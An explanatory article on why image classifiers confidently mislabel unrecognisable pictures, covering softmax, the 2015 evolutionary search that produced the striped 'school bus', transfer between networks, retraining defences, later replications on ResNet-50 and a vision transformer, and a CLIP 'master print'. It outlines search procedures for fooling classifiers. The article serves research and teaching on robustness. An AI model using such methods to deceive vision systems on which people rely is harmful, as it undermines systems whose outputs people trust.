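# Why image-recognition systems mistake patterns for objects: the striped school bus and related cases

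## How an image classifier turns pixels into a label

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Since about 2012 the best ones have been neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples determines the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights. These networks name objects in ordinary photographs about as well as people do. On some other pictures they make surprising mistakes, often with near certainty. One network labelled a flat pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus. Other networks changed their label for a photograph after researchers altered it too slightly for anyone to notice.

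Computer scientists and psychologists have argued for more than a decade about what such errors mean. Some treat them as defects that better training will remove. Others think the networks respond to real regularities in images that people don't use. Much of the argument depends on how a network's scores become percentages and what its training optimises. A photograph of a school bus can illustrate both.

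### The photographs and the list

The list of categories usually comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs arranged by WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The full collection held 14,197,122 images in August 2014, but a model "trained on ImageNet" has normally been trained only on the subset fixed for the annual ImageNet competition in 2012. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), that subset has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, with 50,000 more for validation and 100,000 for the final test. The categories include "school bus" and 118 breeds of dog, by the count in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Only three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

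The organisers collected candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one contained the intended object. The labels are accurate; Russakovsky and colleagues found five errors when they checked 1,500 test images by hand. But each photograph has only one label, which does not record where the object is or which pixels belong to it. The organisers also drew boxes around objects for a separate task, and these show that in an average category one object fills 35.8% of the picture. Much of the rest is road, sky or lawn, and the label "school bus" applies to all of it as much as to the bus.

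### From pixels to scores

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A variant of it won the 2012 competition. The correct label was missing from its five top-ranked labels on 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Later networks are larger and more accurate, but AlexNet is simple enough to follow step by step.

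The classifier receives the bus photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the input is only a list of 150,528 numbers.

The first layer contains 96 pattern detectors, each a block of 363 weights (11 × 11 × 3). The program lays the block over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The program then shifts the block four pixels along and repeats the calculation, until it has covered the whole image. It replaces any negative result with zero. One detector might respond strongly wherever yellow meets black along a horizontal line, and another wherever a bright area has a dark area to its left.

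The second layer runs the same procedure on the outputs of the first, so its detectors respond to combinations, such as a corner or a run of parallel lines. Some layers are followed by a step called pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood and so discards some information about exactly where a pattern was. AlexNet has five layers of sliding detectors, followed by three layers in which every unit uses all the outputs of the previous layer and so draws on every part of the picture. The last layer has 1,000 units, one per category, and each produces a score for its category, called a logit, which can be any size, positive or negative.

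Whatever the network has learned about buses is stored in its 60 million weights. No programmer gave it a drawing or definition of a bus.

### From scores to confidence

A function called softmax converts the scores into confidences, which are shares of probability between 0 and 100%. If $z_i$ is the score of category $i$, its confidence is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over every category on the list. Suppose that the list had only three entries and that the bus photograph produced scores of 12, 4 and 3.

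| Category | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 12 | 162,755 | 99.95% |
| Minibus | 4 | 55 | 0.03% |
| Taxi | 3 | 20 | 0.01% |

The exponential turns the school bus's eight-point lead over the minibus into a ratio of nearly 3,000 to one. If the other 997 ImageNet categories were restored and each scored zero, the school bus would still get 99.3%.

Subtracting ten from every score leaves 2, −6 and −7 but doesn't change the confidences, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. So a confidence of 99.95% means that one category scored far higher than the others on the list, but the evidence for it may still be weak in absolute terms.

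*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the information softmax removes. A network trained to sort small photographs into ten categories of animals and vehicles gave a confidence of 0.99 to a picture of a house number, which fit none of the categories, and 1.0 to a picture that did fit one. The confidences were close because softmax divides out the overall level of the scores, which differed a good deal. The logarithm of the softmax denominator, a measure of that level, was 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the other picture.

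Confidences must also add up to 100%, so a classifier without a "none of these" option has to divide the full amount among its listed categories, whatever the picture. It could divide the amount evenly, as one might hope it would for a meaningless picture. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave random noise to a network trained on the ten handwritten digits. An even split would have given each digit 10%, but the network's average confidence in its chosen digit was 91%. They attributed this to the exponential used in converting scores to percentages, since a small addition to one score can shift the percentages a lot.

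High confidence is still some evidence that a picture shows something on the network's list, at least if nobody has designed the picture to produce it. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that correct answers tend to come with higher confidence than mistakes or answers to off-list pictures. In one test, they compared photographs that a network had classified correctly with pictures of unrelated scenes. In a random pair, the correctly classified photograph had the higher confidence about 95% of the time.

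Because the categories share a total of 100%, similar ones compete. If the minibus score in the table rose to 12, the school bus would fall to 50% even though its own score had not changed. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) noted in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that an image can get high confidence as a Japanese spaniel only if it scores low as a Blenheim spaniel, which makes a near-certain answer harder to get among dogs than among categories with few close relatives.

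### What training optimises

Before training, the weights are random and so are the answers. AlexNet's training ran through the labelled photographs in batches of 128. For each batch the training program computed the confidences, compared them with the labels and adjusted every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the confidence in the correct label. Formally, Krizhevsky and colleagues maximised the average logarithm of that confidence. This is the same as minimising a penalty, the "loss", of

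$$-\ln p_{\text{correct}}$$

With the scores in the table, the loss is about 0.0005 if the photograph is labelled "school bus" and 8.0 if it is labelled "minibus".

The derivative of this expression shows how much each photograph changes the scores during training. As Liu and colleagues wrote it out, the correct category's score rises in proportion to $1 - p_{\text{correct}}$, and every other score falls in proportion to the confidence the classifier assigns to that category. The increase is proportional to 0.7 when the classifier has 30% confidence in the right answer, but only to 0.0005 at 99.95%, when the photograph has almost stopped contributing.

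The training objective depends only on the correct label and the confidence the network assigns to it. It has no term for wheels or windows, or for where the wheels should be. Any feature that helps separate "school bus" from the other 999 labels reduces the loss, whether it is the vehicle's outline or just its paint. Once a few such features have brought confidence on the training photographs close to 100%, learning others reduces the loss very little. The network may still learn to represent the whole object, because overall shape also separates the labels, but training does not require it. When a network learns a rule that works on the training photographs but fails when conditions change, researchers call that rule a shortcut.

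Nguyen and colleagues described the same gap in terms of probability. A classifier of this kind is a discriminative model, which estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given picture $x$. A generative model would also estimate $p(x)$, how likely such a picture is to occur at all, and could reduce its confidence in a label when that value is low. A discriminative model lacks this check. It divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one per label, and the region for "school bus" can extend far beyond anything that resembles a photograph of a bus. With 256 brightness levels for each of AlexNet's 150,528 inputs, the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits, and the training set contains only 1.28 million of them.

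### Convolutional networks and their successors

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same small detectors across the whole image in a series of layers. Early layers can combine only neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine information from distant parts of the image. Most of the classic experiments on misclassification used networks of this type, trained on ImageNet labels.

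The vision transformer described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sliding detectors with a mechanism called self-attention. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, self-attention updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, so even the first layer can combine information from a front wheel and a rear window. The network starts with no information about which patches are adjacent and has to learn all spatial relations from examples. It is still trained to predict the correct label. When trained on ImageNet alone, these models scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks. After training on collections of 14 to 300 million images, they matched or beat those networks, and the best reached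 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet.

An image-text model learns from captions and needs no fixed list of categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the best-known one, OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. One network converts the picture into a list of numbers and a second does the same for the text. Training increases the similarity between the lists for true pairs and reduces it for mismatched ones. To use CLIP as a classifier, the user writes a short caption for each category, and the caption most similar to the picture gives the label. Softmax over those captions produces the confidences, so the model must still choose from a list, but the user now writes it.

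A vision-language model connects an image network, often one taken from an image-text model, to a language model like those behind chat assistants. Developers typically train the combination to predict, word by word, the text that describes a picture or answers a question about it. The model still uses softmax, but over possible next words. Unlike AlexNet, it can therefore answer "yellow and black stripes" or decline to name an object.

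### Colour, texture and two sorts of shape

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, separated three kinds of information a network could use in an image: colour, texture and shape. In the bus photograph, colour is the yellow itself, wherever it appears. Texture is repeated patterns and fine surface detail, like the ribbing along the side panels. Shape is contours and spatial arrangement, either global, like the outline of the vehicle, or local, like the curve of a wheel or the edge of a window.

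Colour, texture and shape can be separated in practice. Burgert and colleagues removed colour by converting pictures to grey, and reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while largely preserving edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the outline but leaves sizeable parts intact, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up many of those parts.

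Configural shape is the arrangement of an object's parts, such as a bus's row of windows above the wheels and its bonnet in front of the windscreen. Global outline does not fully capture this arrangement. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) illustrates the difference between local and configural shape with a rabbit, whose ears may be enough to identify it but often are not. The ears are local shape, while their position on the head and body is configural. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, called sensitivity to such arrangements a hallmark of human object perception. A sheet of yellow and black stripes has a school bus's colour and some of its surface pattern but none of its configuration.

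A model can score well on ImageNet without being very sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it labels both pictures correctly, and guessing succeeds less than 2% of the time. A vision transformer trained on labels, with 76.35% accuracy on ImageNet, was correct on 23.61% of the pairs. SigLIP, an image-text model built on the same type of transformer, had slightly lower ImageNet accuracy, 74.96%, but was correct on 77.78% of the pairs. The two models differ in both training data and objective, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause of the gap.

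## Yellow and black stripes labelled a school bus

The striped picture comes from experiments that Nguyen and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in June 2015. It shows alternating bars of yellow and black, with no wheels, windows or outline, and the network labelled it a school bus with more than 99% confidence. Journalists made the bus famous, but in the paper Nguyen and colleagues discuss other pictures from the same experiments, such as a "starfish", a "baseball" and a "remote control".

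A program started with random pictures, altered them over thousands of rounds and kept the alterations that raised the network's confidence. On the technology site Slashdot, anguyen8, in *Research Highlights How AI Sees*, called this "survival of the school-bus-iest". Popular accounts often imply that the network happened upon some stripes and mistook them for a bus. Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015), a reprint of a Wired article, called the pictures "simple, randomly generated imagery", although it went on to describe this process.

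Most pictures that show no object from the ImageNet list don't get a near-certain label. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues connected a close copy of AlexNet to a webcam. When the camera showed a person and no object from the list, no category got a high confidence, though the percentages fluctuated with the camera's electronic noise. The striped picture labelled a school bus is therefore evidence that confidently mislabelled pictures exist and that a fairly simple search can find them, but it doesn't show how often a network goes wrong in ordinary use.

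### How the search worked

The search program was an evolutionary algorithm. It made copies of pictures with random changes, kept the copies that the network classified with higher confidence and discarded the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted a picture for every one of the 1,000 categories, so they used a variant called MAP-Elites, which keeps one champion per category and improves them all in a single run:

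1. The program generates random pictures and has the network classify them. For each category it stores the picture with the highest confidence so far, however low that is.
2. It picks one of the stored pictures at random, copies it and mutates the copy.
3. The network classifies the copy, which produces 1,000 confidences, one per category.
4. The program compares each confidence with the record for that category. Wherever the copy beats the record, it becomes the new champion.
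5. The program goes back to step 2.

Suppose the best "school bus" image so far gets 8% confidence from the network, and a copy with slightly yellower bands gets 9%. The copy replaces the original. If the copy also gets 3% for "taxi", where the record was 2%, it becomes the best "taxi" image too, and its descendants can score higher still in that category.

This second sort of replacement is called goal switching. According to *AI-GAs* (2019), it was essential in a related project that evolved recognisable images, because it let the search escape dead ends where no small change to the current champion helped. It also means the striped bus may descend from pictures that were once champions of quite different categories.

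The program needs only the network's confidences, not its weights. None of the five steps rewards or penalises resemblance to a real object. The program would have kept a picture with wheels and windows for the school bus category if it had scored higher than the stripes.

### Pixels and patterns

A mutation can only change what the program stores about a picture, so how the program stores pictures affects which ones the search finds. Nguyen and colleagues tried two storage methods.

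The pixel encoding stores every pixel separately. Each pixel has one number for hue, one for saturation and one for brightness, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 numbers, all random at the start. At first each number has a 10% chance of changing when the program copies the picture, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Because neighbouring pixels change independently, the results look like television static.

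The pattern encoding stores a small formula instead. Its technical name is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. The program feeds in a pixel's horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$, the formula returns a colour, and the program repeats this for every pixel. The formula combines simple functions, including sine waves and bell curves. Take one of the simplest cases:

$$\text{colour}(x, y) = f(\sin(ky))$$

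The colour depends only on height, so each row of pixels has a single colour. The sine wave makes the colours alternate from top to bottom, which produces horizontal stripes. A mutation that changes $k$ alters the width of all the stripes. A bell curve applied to $x$ gives left-right symmetry. The formulas start simple and gain parts over time, so the search tries plain, regular pictures before complicated ones.

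Stripes are therefore among the easiest things for this program to draw, and it would probably have tried them whatever categories were on the list. This partly explains the form of the bus picture. The classifier, not the drawing program, determined which label yellow and black stripes received.

The pattern encoding can also draw recognisable things. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used it to breed pictures, choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation and naming the objects that emerged. When Nguyen and colleagues gave some of these pictures to AlexNet, its top label was often related to the visitor's name for the object. The researchers had hoped a search guided by the network would produce recognisable pictures too.

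### How confident the network became

The first experiments used handwritten digits and a small network that misread only 0.94% of its test images. With the pixel encoding, every run of the search produced static for all ten digits that the network labelled as the intended digit with at least 99.99% confidence, in under 50 generations. The pattern encoding reached 99.99% within a few generations. None of the pictures looked like handwriting, but some of the patterns had features of the digit. Pictures labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half.

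Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the result might be explained by the digit network having learned from only 60,000 images. They also tested AlexNet, which had learned from more than twenty times as many. They averaged its confidence over ten crops of each picture, five of them mirror images, so that a pattern had to work in more than one position. The table gives the results of five runs with each encoding.

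| | Pixel encoding | Pattern encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Median confidence over the 1,000 categories | 21.59% | 88.11% |
| Categories with high confidence | 45 reached 99% | most |

For comparison, the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that AlexNet's median confidence on the 50,000 real photographs in the ImageNet validation set was 60.3%. The median was 86.7% for photographs the network labelled correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. A typical evolved pattern thus scored about as high as a correctly labelled photograph, and a rule that discarded low-confidence answers would have kept most of the patterns. The comparison somewhat favours the patterns, since each came from thousands of rounds of selection, whereas the photographs were not selected for their scores.

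The figure for static is more likely to be much lower because the search was weak than because a large training set protects a network against static. If the mutation rate kept halving as described, a copy differed from its parent in nearly 20,000 numbers at the start, about 19 after 10,000 generations and fewer than one on average after 15,000, so the search had almost stopped for the last quarter of the run.

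Gradient ascent did much better. It uses the network's weights to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the confidence, then shifts every pixel in the direction that increases it. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise. In all 20 categories they showed, they reached 99.99% confidence with pictures that were mostly unrecognisable.

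Dogs and cats were the hardest categories for the pattern encoding. One possible reason is that similar breeds compete for shares of the network's confidence, which must total 100%. Another is that ImageNet includes so many breeds that the network saw far more photographs of dogs and cats than of most other things, and may have learned them more thoroughly. The experiments couldn't separate the two explanations. Networks should be harder to fool when they have more categories if competition is the cause, or when they are trained on more images if the amount of data is.

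Nguyen and colleagues used the term "fooling images" for pictures like these, which people can't recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence. They relied on their own judgement of what people can recognise, and other researchers later tested this with volunteers. Many of the patterns make some sense to a viewer who knows the label. The starfish picture has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball has red stitching on white, and the remote control has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues called these discriminative features, meaning features that help to tell one category from the others, whether or not they are part of the object's shape.

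One category can have several such features. In one run, the highest-scoring images for three kinds of lizard looked alike, as did those for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Another run produced a different design for the same lizards that also worked. Stripes were enough for "school bus", but other patterns may have worked too.

### The same pictures on other networks

Some readers thought the exercise proved little. One commenter under the Slashdot post compared it to discovering a fixed sequence of answers that would pass this year's SAT, and then declaring that standardised tests are easy to cheat. Another predicted that a different network trained on the same photographs would almost certainly not make the same mistakes.

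Nguyen and colleagues had tested this. They trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved 1,000 patterns on each and ran them through the other. On average, the second network gave 64.4% of the patterns the same label as the first. Two networks choosing at random among 1,000 labels would agree about 0.1% of the time. Most of the patterns therefore contained something that both networks had learned from the photographs, and the commenter's prediction was wrong.

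The objection still had some force, because confidence carried over between the networks much less well than labels did. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the patterns. When they agreed on the label, the network used in the search was more confident 96.6% of the time. Selection had apparently found a cue that both networks responded to, then tuned it to the peculiarities of one.

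Agreement fell further between networks of different design. GoogLeNet was newer and more accurate than AlexNet but was trained on the same photographs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the patterns evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Both rates are far above chance, but most of the patterns got a different label from the second network. Both networks were early designs, and researchers have since repeated the experiment on later ones.

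An attacker with access to several networks could run the search against all of them. One test scored pictures by their average confidence across AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, the search had found pictures that averaged at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories, which requires at least 70% from each network. The median over all categories was 65.2%, so combining networks made the search harder but did not prevent it.

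### Repeated parts and the shape of the whole

Many of the patterns repeat one element over and over. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the repetition raised the confidence score or was only a by-product of the drawing program, which tends to produce repetition. They removed the extra copies from some of the pictures by hand. In many of these pictures the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it.

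They inferred from this that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. A real remote control has a limited number of buttons in a particular layout, and a real fox has two ears. They argued that if the network had properly learned these arrangements, far too many buttons or ears should lower its confidence.

Removing copies of a repeated part showed that the extra copies add to the score, but it didn't show that the network had learned nothing about arrangement. A network could use both the number of parts and their arrangement, giving a high score to a remote control with its buttons in the right places and also to a field of many buttons. Testing for this would require changing only the positions of the parts, which the experiment didn't do. Similarly, the stripes were sufficient for the label "school bus", but it doesn't follow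 that the network ignored the wheels in a photograph of a bus.

Yosinski, one of the three researchers, said in an interview that the networks had encoded only the knowledge needed to tell fire trucks from other categories, not what they would need to produce an image of one (Steele, 2015, *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns*).

Three months later he and his co-authors had evidence that complicated this view. Yosinski and colleagues ran gradient ascent again, but after each step they made the picture slightly more like a photograph by reducing extreme pixel values, blurring fine detail and blanking out pixels that mattered little. The results were far from photographic, yet a viewer could usually guess the category from a set of them. Some showed beetles whose parts fitted together across more than 100 pixels. The adjustments contained no information about beetles, so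 the arrangement must have come from the classifier. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the network had encoded a jaguar's spots and, to some extent, its four legs, whereas the standard account of the time held that a network learns to detect jaguars by their spots and ignores their legs.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune returned to the question in a 2019 survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. They noted that pictures made by gradient ascent for "bell pepper" often contain several scattered pieces of shiny green skin instead of one pepper, but left open whether the network had learned only the pieces. A search that alters pixels individually can add another piece far more easily than it can coordinate changes across a whole picture, so it might produce scattered pieces even from a network that had learned the whole pepper.

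### Training on the fooling images

If fooling images resemble nothing in the training set, an obvious remedy is to add them to it. Nguyen and colleagues put patterns that had fooled one network into a new category and trained a new network on the enlarged set. They then searched again for images that would fool the new network.

Each retrained digit network learned to reject the old patterns, but the search found new ones that fooled it. The researchers added 6,000 patterns to the training images as an eleventh category, then another 1,000 after each further round, until they had trained fifteen networks in succession. Patterns made up about a quarter of the last network's training images. Median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

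The remedy worked much better for ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterns as a 1,001st category, about seven times as many images as an ordinary category contains. The network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while its accuracy on real photographs stayed the same. They needed that many examples because a smaller category did not prevent fooling.

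The network hadn't necessarily become better at recognising objects. Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 of the recognisable pictures from PicBreeder that weren't in its training set, and it put 45 of them, or 64%, in the new category. These answers were correct in one sense, because the pictures came from the same kind of drawing program, but people could see what the pictures showed. The network had learned to spot the program's style, and it applied the label to recognisable drawings as well as meaningless ones.

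This may also explain why the digits turned out differently. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that smooth, computer-drawn patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from pen strokes. They did not report whether the retrained ImageNet network was still fooled by static or by images made with gradient ascent. If it had only learned to recognise one program's style, it would probably still be fooled by both.

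### Why an improbable picture can get a near-certain label

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that a discriminative model such as AlexNet estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the picture, but not $p(x)$, the probability of the picture itself. The two can differ greatly, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that there are 1,000 categories, all equally common. For a certain striped picture, the probability of getting exactly this picture from the category "bus" is $10^{-12}$, and from each of the other 999 categories it is $10^{-18}$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of "bus" as its share of the total:

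$$p(\text{bus} \mid x) = \frac{10^{-12}}{10^{-12} + 999 \times 10^{-18}} \approx 0.999$$

The system gives the striped picture a 99.9% probability of being a school bus, although almost no bus looks like this. The picture is very improbable as an image of a school bus, but a million times less probable as an image of anything else. An ordinary photograph of a bus is $10^8$ times more probable under every label, so the ratios between labels are unchanged and the system again gives 99.9%.

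| Picture | Probability under "bus" | Probability under each other category | $p(\text{bus} \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-10}$ | 99.9% | about $10^{-7}$ |
| Stripes | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-18}$ | 99.9% | about $10^{-15}$ |

The pictures have identical confidences and differ only in the last column. A generative model would also have the values in that column, so it could give less weight to its answer for the stripes.

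If the picture in this example must belong to one of the 1,000 categories, "bus" is by far the best answer, so the 99.9% isn't a mistake. A real network has a further problem, because its training fits $p(y \mid x)$ only on photographs and leaves its answers on other pictures more or less unconstrained. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which Nguyen and colleagues cited on this point, gives a reason why those answers tend to be confident. Networks consist largely of parts that behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. A linear score keeps rising as a picture moves further in a favourable direction, even after the picture stops resembling any photograph. A picture with many thousands of pixels can move in a great many directions.

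The experiments support some of this explanation. Two kinds of evolutionary search, as well as gradient ascent, found pictures that networks labelled confidently even though they were unlike anything in the training set, so the region that a network assigns to "school bus" extends well beyond photographs of buses. But the searches found individual pictures and did not measure the region's size. The experiments also did not test the claim about generative models. In 2015 no generative model could handle images as varied as ImageNet's, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote that the test would have to wait.

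The later work on gradient ascent offers some indirect support. In their 2019 survey Nguyen and colleagues described the search as a sequence of steps in which $c$ is the target category:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y{=}c \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \text{noise}$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the picture towards higher confidence for the target category, and the $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards pictures that are likely to occur. Setting $\epsilon_2$ to zero treats all pictures as equally likely, and the search then produces fooling images. The blurring and other adjustments of 2015 roughly approximated the missing term and made the pictures more recognisable. Later, a separate network trained to produce realistic images did this much more effectively. However, as noted in the survey, the stronger the added term,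 the harder it is to know whether a feature in the result came from the classifier or from that term.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, built a generative classifier for handwritten digits, partly in response to the fooling images. They trained a separate model of what each digit looks like and applied Bayes' rule to the ten results. This method wasn't enough by itself because, as in the worked example, one probability can be far larger than the rest even when all ten are tiny. So they added a small constant to each probability before calculating the shares.

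In the bus example, a constant of $10^{-9}$ would leave the confidence for the ordinary photograph at 98.9% but cut it for the stripes to 0.1%, the same as for every other category. Schott and colleagues also tried the constant in ordinary convolutional networks, where it did not improve results on unrecognisable images, probably because their scores don't measure how probable a picture is. A search for high confidence can push the winning score so high that a small constant makes no difference.

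## The stripes experiment repeated on later networks

Nguyen and colleagues used networks from 2012 to 2014. Later networks classify ordinary photographs more accurately, so they might also resist fooling images better. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) tested this by repeating both evolutionary searches, for patterns and for static, on three ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, which Nguyen and colleagues had also used; ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network; and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

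All three networks still assigned labels with high confidence to pictures nobody could recognise. The networks are research classifiers with 1,000 fixed categories, and the newest design dates from 2020, so the results don't carry over directly to the frontier models of 2026.

### Longer searches

The 2015 pattern search classified 2,000 pictures per category, or two million in total, and the search for static classified 8,000 per category. Gupta and colleagues repeated both searches with the same numbers of pictures, then with 50,000 per category. They also tried a new method that places coloured dots on a black picture. The table shows the median confidence across the 1,000 categories.

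| Search | Pictures tried per category | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, 2015 budget | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Patterns, longer search | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Static, 2015 budget | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Static, longer search | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Dots on black | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

With the 2015 budgets, AlexNet's figures are close to the original 88.11% and 21.59%, so the repeat seems faithful. The longer search for static raised AlexNet's median from about 26% to almost 100%, which confirms that the 2015 search was too weak.

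ResNet-50 was the hardest network to fool with patterns. In long searches, it was also the hardest to fool with static. But its resistance partly reflected the limited length of the shorter searches, because more attempts raised its median by 30 points for patterns and 51 for static. The longer pattern search took about 75 hours on a current graphics processor.

With the original budget, the vision transformer's median confidence for static was 95%, while both convolutional networks were still below 30%. Gupta and colleagues call the transformer the most vulnerable of the three, although AlexNet's confidence was higher for patterns. They suggest that pictures the transformer labels confidently are unusually common among random noise. The experiment can't show that self-attention is the cause, because it included only one transformer, which differs from the other networks in other ways too.

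### A few hundred dots

The new method is simpler than the evolutionary searches and keeps only one picture per category:

1. The program starts with a black picture.
2. It chooses a pixel at random, and one of that pixel's three colour values, and sets the value to a random number.
3. If the network's confidence in the target category rises, the program keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50,000 times.

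Each picture has 150,528 colour values. The program can try changing at most a third of them, and it keeps very few of the changes. ResNet-50 reached its median of 98.02% with 1.25% of the pixels changed, or about 630, and ViT-B/16 reached 99.61% with 3.62% changed, or about 1,800. The rest of each picture stayed black. For ResNet-50, the program produced pictures for all 1,000 categories in about 35 minutes.

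Some attempts failed, which the medians do not show. ResNet-50's mean confidence was only 79.53%, because confidence stayed low for a minority of categories, and AlexNet's was 75.42%. The transformer's mean was 99.41%, so it had hardly any such categories. Starting from a white picture also worked, though more slowly, and starting from random coloured pixels worked least well.

These pictures complicate the 2015 account of fooling images. Many of the evolved patterns made some sense to a viewer who knew the label, but people can see nothing related to the object in a scatter of dots. The dots might form an arrangement that networks learn from photographs, or they might depend on peculiarities of a single network. Showing them to a second network could help to tell which. Many of the 2015 patterns also fooled a second network, so the striped bus is better evidence than the dots about what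 networks learn from photographs.

### Retraining only the last layer

Gupta and colleagues also tried the remedy of adding a category for fooling images. They collected 12,000 fooling images for each combination of classifier and search, used 10,000 of them for training and then searched again. The table shows the median confidence before and after.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
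| Patterns, 2015 budget | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Static, longer search | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| Dots on black | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Retraining clearly worked in one case out of nine. ResNet-50's median for static fell from 79.51% to 2.60%, and the search succeeded for 35% of categories, down from 96%. In the other eight cases, the median fell by at most seven percentage points, and in several it rose. Retraining did slow the search using dots, but the comparison favored the dots because the program made 150,000 attempts per category after retraining, up from 50,000.

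The results differ most from those of 2015 for patterns on AlexNet. In 2015, retraining with about as many added images cut the median confidence to 11.7%. But Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network on the enlarged collection, whereas Gupta and colleagues froze all the weights except those in the last layer. The earlier layers therefore responded to patterns and dots exactly as before, and the last layer could only learn to combine those responses differently.

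This difference probably explains much of the gap. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, but their experiment supports this only for retraining the last layer. They didn't test whether a ResNet-50 or a transformer trained from the start with fooling images would resist them.

### One picture for many captions

A search can also find images that fool image-text models such as CLIP. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for a single picture that would match many unrelated captions.

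CLIP scores the match between a picture's list of numbers and a caption's by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. In practice even a photograph and its correct caption score only about 0.3. Freiberger and colleagues chose ten captions, each with the title and artist of a famous painting. At every step their program found the caption that the current picture matched worst and adjusted the pixels to improve that match. If $s(x, c_k)$ is the similarity between picture $x$ and caption $c_k$, the program was maximising

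$$\min_k s(x, c_k)$$

The resulting picture was unrecognisable, yet it scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten captions. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles, so by CLIP's scores the picture matched "Mona Lisa" better than the actual painting did.

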